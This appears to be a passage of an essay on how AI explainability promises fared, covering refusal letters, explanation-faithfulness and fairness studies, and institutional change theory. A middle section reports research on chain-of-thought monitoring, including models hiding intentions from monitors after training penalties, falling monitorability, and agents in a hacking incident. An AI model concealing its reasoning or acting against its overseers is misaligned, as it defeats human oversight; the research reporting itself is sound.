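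Models also need written steps for fewer problems than they used to. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, but even the older models could have handled the imaginary lender's formula without writing anything.

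### Reasons written for the person refused

A lender can use a formula to decide whether to lend and a language model only to write the refusal letter. Anyone who has the formula can then find the real reasons, but the letter can still mislead.

Suppose the lender's policy rejects anyone who earns less than €35,000 or has missed a payment in the past year. The applicant fails both rules, but the letter mentions only her income. The letter is accurate, but if she gets a raise and applies again the following month, the lender will refuse her again because of the missed payment.

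*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) measured how often this happens, using seven sets of rules, including American rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Since the rules were exact, a program could work out every reason for each refusal. Twenty language models received the request, the decision and the rules, and wrote 141,750 explanations in all. Another model listed the facts each explanation cited, and the program checked whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. To pass, an explanation had to cite at least one fact from every reason that was enough by itself for a refusal.

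For refusals with more than one reason, the results depended heavily on the model.

| Models | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92% to 99% |

The commercial models' average fell to 84 per cent when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Across all the models, 37 per cent of explanations that gave at least one true reason in full still left the person facing another refusal. Checking whether the stated reasons were true did no better than chance at finding these failures. A strong language model could find most of them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

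The standard for passing was also lenient, because an explanation could pass without saying what to change. Arunkumar V had 13 models write explanations directly to the applicant, then made exactly the changes they proposed. Those changes reversed the decision for 8 to 56 per cent of explanations, depending on the model.

The cases were artificial, and the study gave every combination of facts the same weight, so it cannot show how often real letters fail. No refused applicants took part. The study's practical advice is still sound. Asking for every reason raised the pass rate of the 14 weaker open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, and three models given a full list of the reasons had an average pass rate of 95 per cent. A lender can produce such a list if it decides by formula, but not if it lets a language model decide. One strong open model's pass rate dropped from 97 to 58 per cent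 when it had to explain decisions without seeing the rules.

Applicants might also get explanations of different quality for the same decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, May 2026) tested this with 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic group, which the prompt usually signalled with a name. Five models explained a decision already stated in the prompt, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Software compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and the number of distinct reasons.

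All eight measures showed highly significant differences, but this result means little. Veldanda ignored the direction of each difference, so ten extra words for a man and ten extra words for a woman both counted as a gap of ten. Any two texts that are not identical will differ by some amount, so the test would probably have come out positive even if the models had treated every group equally. Comparing pairs of names from the same group would have shown how much variation to expect.

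The results that show which group received more are more useful. Women received explanations that were on average 17.3 words longer than men's and contained more distinct reasons. Muslims received 1.55 fewer reasons than Christians, though this rests on only eight scenarios. Explanations given to racial minorities and white people differed in length by about two words, which was not significant. Of 25 comparisons of this kind, four passed the usual 5 per cent threshold, and chance alone would produce about one. This is modest evidence of unequal treatment in particular cases, but it does not show that minorities generally get worse explanations.

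The choice of model mattered more. The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen occasionally gave one person fewer than ten words and the other several paragraphs. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain with equal care, did not significantly reduce the differences in length or tone.

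The model's explanations in Veldanda's study could not have been faithful to its own decision, because someone else had supplied the outcome and the model wrote reasons for it. The same is true when a lender records a refusal and then asks a chatbot to write a suitable justification.

### Who gets to read the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the full text. Google and Anthropic later adopted summaries for many of their own models. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full, and anyone who runs an open model can read all the text it generates.

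Developers have reasons to withhold a model's reasoning text. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that competitors could use it to train their own models and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. They also warn that penalising certain content in the reasoning during training can teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. A company that publishes every chain of thought has more reason to make the text presentable, which could make it less informative for the safety staff who monitor it.

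A lender that sees only a summary of the model's reasoning may miss factors that the full text mentions. Even an accurate summary will omit the applicant's address if the full text omitted it. The lender cannot compare the summary with the full text, or edit the full text to see whether the decision changes.

Developers use the full reasoning text mainly for their own monitoring, in which one AI system typically reviews what another does and writes. A monitor can be worth running even if the reasoning reveals only some misbehaviour. After its agents were involved in a hacking incident at Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring their chains of thought would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time.

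This use of the text is becoming less dependable too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well outsiders and staff could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and released the model anyway. OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue as models become more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

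Training may be able to reverse some of this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their final output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, and the method also helped with unaltered models. Developers would still have to choose to use it, and outsiders would need a way to check the result.

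Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish measurements of five things: outside access to the reasoning, its legibility, its faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of these, but none had published all five. Their proposal would also let qualified outsiders read the full text, which might include an evaluator such as Schoen but would not include someone refused a loan.

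The lender can still check a summary from outside by repeating the request with changed facts. If the summary gives the missed payment as the reason, but the model refuses just as often when that fact is removed, then either the missed payment had no effect or another reason was enough by itself. The applicant needs to know which. A lender that promised reasons in 2018 can fairly claim to have kept that commitment if it sends only the reasons that pass this check, but not if it forwards summaries unchecked.

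## When does a principle survive reinterpretation?

Whether a principle has survived depends on which part of it had to stay the same. A lender that checks its model's stated reasons before sending them does more work than it did in 2018 to keep the same promise. Other organisations kept the wording of their promises but changed what they did.

### Four things that can last

The labels *kept*, *qualified*, *replaced* and *removed* compare duties. A principle's wording, its purpose, or the protection it gives particular people can also last. Five invented organisations illustrate how some of these can last when others don't.

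| Organisation | What it does now | What lasted | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Still promises to "explain admissions decisions", but publishes a page about its software instead of writing to rejected students | Words | Duty |
| Housing association | Has deleted the word "explainability", but still tells each rejected tenant which facts counted against them | Duty | Words |
| Insurer | Still gives people the true reason for a refusal, but has closed the office that corrected mistakes | Duty | Purpose |
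| Employer | Gives no reasons, but has a second recruiter reread every rejected application without seeing the software's score | Purpose | Duty |
| Bank | Still promises to "explain every refusal", but now explains it to the loan officer instead of the applicant | Words | People protected |

The employer is the hardest to judge because the answer depends on what the reasons were for. The second recruiter may catch more mistakes than the reasons did, but the candidate can no longer use them to argue her own case.

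A principle can serve some of its purposes and fail at others, so purpose is a difficult standard to apply. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, 2023) identifies four purposes that reasons serve in law: making decisions better and more just, supporting due process, confirming that a human exercised judgement, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. It argues that explanations of AI systems for end users fail at the first three or are unsuited to them, but are excellent at lending authority. The paper describes this as dangerous, because language models write persuasively and an explanation can manipulate its reader. If a lender's fluent letters discourage appeals, for example, the reasons they give still serve to strengthen the lender's authority, but they don't help the applicant.

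### How rules change while they stay on the books

Social scientists have studied how institutions change without being abolished. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* begins with the House of Lords, the chamber whose committee made the strictest demand for explanations in 2018. The Labour Party wanted to abolish it in 1900. Instead, governments of three different parties reduced its powers, added life peers and removed most hereditary peers. Over that time, the chamber changed from an assembly of aristocrats into a defender of civil liberties.

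They distinguish four kinds of change:

- **Displacement:** someone removes the old rules and introduces new ones.
- **Layering:** someone adds new rules to the old ones or alongside them, as when conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions but added voluntary private ones.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same while circumstances change, and nobody updates them. Japan's ruling party gained from this when people moved to the cities and it neglected to move parliamentary seats with them.
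- **Conversion:** the rules stay the same, but people deliberately apply them in a new way.

Which kind of change is likely depends on whether a rule's defenders can block change, and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block changes | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot block changes | Displacement | Conversion |

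Nobody outside Google could block a change to its principles, and "relevant explanations" left plenty of room for interpretation. Those conditions should lead to conversion, and by 2023 Google was using the idea of explanation for notices about AI. The 2025 deletion fits less well, since displacement is expected when rules leave little discretion. Perhaps conversion had already made the words easy to delete.

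In the European Union, several institutions can block a new law, and the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is vaguely worded. Mahoney and Thelen's theory therefore predicts drift, with the right covering less and less in practice as language models spread. The Court of Justice instead read the words broadly, and those who can block legislation cannot necessarily block a court. Mahoney and Thelen allow for this outcome, and describe how American officials, civil rights groups and courts turned a deliberately weak part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act into one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

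The four labels are more likely to miss drift than any other change, because a drifting commitment's text stays the same and it therefore counts as *kept*.

The theory may not cover company principles. Social scientists usually define institutions as rules that people cannot change easily or instantly, but a company can rewrite the principles on its website in an afternoon.

### How organisations come to define compliance

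In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) asked why discrimination persisted in American workplaces after virtually every company had adopted a policy against it. Part of the answer was that the law was broad and ambiguous, so managers decided what it meant from day to day. They produced policies and training programmes, many of them largely symbolic. Lawyers and judges then began to treat these programmes as evidence of fair treatment, so the companies had helped to define what obeying the law meant.

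Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases in which a judge took the existence of a grievance procedure, or something like it, as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the procedure worked. Such deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the employee had little power and when the judge had to rule on something unobservable, such as the employer's intentions.

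Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, so sympathy for employers probably doesn't explain it. Employers may still have deserved some of those victories, since an employer with a careful grievance procedure may also discriminate less.

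*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, identifies three conditions for symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of results, and legal intermediaries. Rules on explanation usually meet all three. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance products, and found symbolic compliance in privacy law, with training, audits and paper trails standing in for actual protection.

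A model's real reason for a refusal is at least as hard to observe as an employer's intention. Edelman's work therefore suggests that lenders will come to treat owning an explanation tool, or filing a model's documentation, as explaining their decisions, and that courts will agree. The city of Vienna accepted an uninformative answer in CK's phone-contract case, which fits this prediction. The Court of Justice's ruling in the same case counts against the prediction, but that ruling is less than two years old, and deference in American courts took decades to grow.

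Some compliance measures work. Krieger and colleagues cite research finding that agreements that held employers accountable for goals and timetables increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training did little. A comparable rule for lenders might require that the reasons stated in a minimum share of their refusal letters pass a check against the model, and penalize lenders that fall short.

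### "The promise lapsed because nobody could keep it"

One account of what happened after 2022 blames the technology:

1. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
2. The commitments of 2018 and 2019 promised a faithful account of why a system produced a particular output.
3. Nobody can give such an account for a large language model.
4. The commitments therefore lapsed wherever language models came into use.

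The second premise overstates what many organisations promised. More importantly, a lender can choose not to use an opaque model for refusing loans, as Rudin's case for simple models implies. A man who promises his neighbour a lift and then sells his car is still bound by his promise, even though he can no longer drive her. Likewise, a lender that replaced a formula with a language model caused its own inability to explain its refusals, and it is still bound by its promise to explain them.

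A defender of the argument can reply that simple models cannot do many tasks. A formula with three inputs cannot summarise a paper or draft a speech, so anyone who wants a machine to do those things has to accept an opaque one. This is a good reply for most of what chatbots write, but not for loan refusals, which lenders could already automate with simpler models. A lender that kept its formula might lose customers to rivals whose models read whole letters, but it could still keep its promise to explain its decisions.

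The duty may remain even when an explanation is truly impossible. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) urged European legislators to clarify whether explainability was an obligation in its own right or one part of transparency. If it is only one means to transparency, an organisation that cannot explain an output still owes people some other means. The EU's expert group had treated it that way in its exception for black boxes, under which a lender that could not explain a decision would still have owed something else in place of the explanation.

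### "Organisations updated the promise"

That possibility supports a more favourable account:

1. A principle exists for a purpose, and any particular practice is only a means to it.
2. The purpose of explainability was to let outsiders find out what is wrong with an AI system and hold someone responsible.
3. For general-purpose models, published test results, outside audits and monitoring serve this purpose better than individual explanations do.
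4. Organisations that adopted these measures therefore kept the principle in a new form.

Medicine offers a precedent. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) describes how the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, dealt with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Later versions gave growing weight to patients' right to decide for themselves. Few people would say the association abandoned its principles by revising them.

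The comparison also shows what is wrong with the argument. The change to the medical code gave the patient a say in her own treatment, but when documents replaced explanations, people lost the power that explanations gave them to contest a decision. A refused applicant cannot use a 210-page system card to show that the lender misread her letter.

Supporters of the new forms can answer that data protection and credit law protect the individual, while system cards and outside tests protect the public, so neither has to do both. This describes consumer loans in the EU fairly well. But the individual's protection comes from laws such as the GDPR, which would apply even if no company had ever published a system card. Where no such law applies, as for many Americans turned down by an insurer's or landlord's software, system cards and test reports give the individual no rights to invoke.

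The argument is strongest for dangers that no individual could contest, such as a model's ability to help with weapons. Public testing does more about those dangers than an explanation could. The argument fails when someone uses it to show that a promise to refused applicants survived.

### "The promise never constrained anyone"

Both accounts assume that the commitments once had some force. Two critics of AI ethics give reasons to doubt it.

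Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine and found that it lacked four things: a common aim with a duty to put someone else's interests first, a professional history with settled norms, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and legal or professional accountability. A doctor can lose her licence for neglecting a patient, but a software developer who ignores a code of ethics can at worst be expelled from a professional association and can keep working. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls AI principles meaningless, because their key terms have no agreed content; isolated, because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences.

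Their case comes to this:

1. A principle constrains a company only if it is clear enough to break and breaking it has a cost.
2. The AI principles of 2018 and 2019 were vague and carried no penalty.
3. They therefore constrained nobody, and nobody lost anything when companies rewrote them.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Munn cites an experiment in which instructing software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference compared with a control group. In interviews at five companies developing AI, everyone said that ethics was important but that their development practices didn't take it into account. A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

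A company can enforce its own principles, and even a vague one gives an employee something to cite against a product. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that, in the absence of formal standards, internal auditors check a system against the company's declared principles before release. Google turned down credit products under its principles, though over concerns about bias rather than explanations.

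Some voluntary texts also went on to shape laws. The AI Act took up parts of the EU expert group's guidelines, including the call for explanations, though only for some people. Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that the approach could count as a success if it produced a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to put the interests of users and data subjects first. The AI Act meets only half of that test, because it is a unified framework but does not require a lender to put an applicant's interests before its own.

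Critics can reply that the law owes little to the principles, since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, before most of the principles existed. Munn adds that attention to ethics let companies put off legislation. Principles may have both delayed legislation and shaped it, since they can hold up a law for several years and then supply its wording. It is too strong to say that principles never constrain companies, but the evidence suggests they do so very little until somebody enforces them.

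### Did binding duties last and voluntary ones not?

Ten commitments in force at some point in 2018 or 2019 have histories clear enough to compare. The law may not explain which of them survived reinterpretation.

| | Kept | Qualified, replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | GDPR; US Regulation B; Canada's directive; UK data protection law | None |
| Voluntary | Microsoft's principle; IBM's principle | OECD; EU experts' guidelines; Singapore; Google |

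All four binding duties were kept, compared with two of the six voluntary commitments. If six of the ten had been labelled "kept" at random, all four binding duties would have been among them about one time in 14. British data protection law began as a copy of the GDPR, and leaving it out as a duplicate raises the chance to about one in eight. Ten cases are too few to support a general rule, and the sample has more serious problems than its size.

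Regulation B dates from the 1970s and had outlasted several generations of credit technology by 2018. Rules that failed early are no longer around to be counted. The table omits the House of Lords' proposal to ban unexplainable systems because the government rejected it, so the only binding duties it includes are ones that were adopted. The voluntary texts are included mostly because they were famous, and if a small company deleted its promise in 2023, probably nobody noticed.

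The answer also depends on when the assessment is made. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) observed that, six years after the GDPR passed, scholars were still debating what its right to explanation meant, and that the debate had brought citizens little concrete benefit. Until the rulings of 2023 and 2025, one could have concluded that binding duties last but achieve little. The table omits Article 86 of the AI Act because hardly anyone can enforce it before December 2027, so it is too early to tell whether it will last.

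New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a binding duty can achieve. It concerns bias rather than explanation, but it applies to the kind of decision that worried people in 2018. Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen candidates have had to commission an independent audit and publish an "impact ratio", the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. Employers decide whether the law covers them, and they do not have to act on a disparity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

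Even the required figure can mislead. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish ratios for single positions from ratios that combine many positions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The software selects 40 men and 20 women for the first, and 20 men and 40 women for the second. The combined ratio is 1.0, although women were selected at half the men's rate for the first job and men at half the women's rate for the second.

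A precise duty, an active enforcer and a person entitled to complain may each matter more to a principle's survival than whether it is legally binding. Regulation B names a specific duty, to give the principal reasons, and a federal agency enforces it. The GDPR's wording was vague, but OQ and CK could take their complaints to an authority and then to court. New York's law is as binding as either, yet it lets employers decide whether they are covered. Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

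### What else changed at the same time

Competition intensified between 2022 and 2025, alongside the arrival of language models. Mittelstadt had warned in 2019 that companies may discard ethical considerations that conflict with commercial incentives, and Google gave global competition for leadership in AI as one of its reasons for rewriting its principles. But Microsoft and IBM also faced competition and kept theirs. Competition may have more influence on which promises a company funds than on which ones it keeps on its website.

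Governments changed as well. Mahoney and Thelen note that American workplace safety has varied widely between presidents under the same law, depending on how vigorously officials enforced it. Google published its new principles about two weeks after a new US administration took office in January 2025, and the federal consumer bureau withdrew much guidance that May. The timing suggests a connection, but Google had already weakened its promise in practice under the previous administration.

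Public concern also moved from unfair decisions towards catastrophe. In 2018, newspapers were covering sentencing scores and recruiting software, and by 2025 California legislators were writing rules about catastrophic risk. Mittelstadt observed that reputational risk matters to a company only while the public is paying attention. The shift in concern could therefore explain why developers now write at length about weapons and hardly at all about people refused loans, but it doesn't explain why Canada expanded its duty to explain individual decisions in 2023.

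### A comparison that could separate the causes

A better study would start with a list made before the outcome was known, such as the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues had collected by April 2019. Researchers could trace what became of each guideline, including the obscure ones, and have people classify each outcome without knowing who wrote the guideline or whether a law backed it.

That would still measure only wording. To find out what language models did to the duty itself, researchers would need refusal letters from lenders that adopted them and from lenders that kept their formulas, before and after the change. They could then check what share of the letters gave a true reason and calculate

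effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (F₂ − F₁)

where A is the share among lenders that adopted language models, F is the share among those that kept formulas, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for before and after. If the adopters' share fell from 80 to 50 per cent while the other lenders' fell from 80 to 70, language models would account for 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 would come from something that affected everyone, such as a change of government. The calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same path, which may be false if the lenders that cared least about explanations were the first to buy language models.

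Similar comparisons could isolate the other causes. Public agencies could be compared with private lenders that use the same model, since they differ in how much competition they face. Lenders in countries that changed government could be compared with lenders in countries that did not. If concern about catastrophe drew attention away from refused applicants, the decline should be steeper at companies that develop powerful models than at lenders that only rent them.

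The most useful subject for studying the effect of law would be a bank that uses the same language model to refuse applicants in both Vienna and Singapore. Researchers could compare the refusal letters it sent in each city in the same year. They would have to get the letters from the bank or the applicants, because the bank's published principles would probably be identical in both cities.
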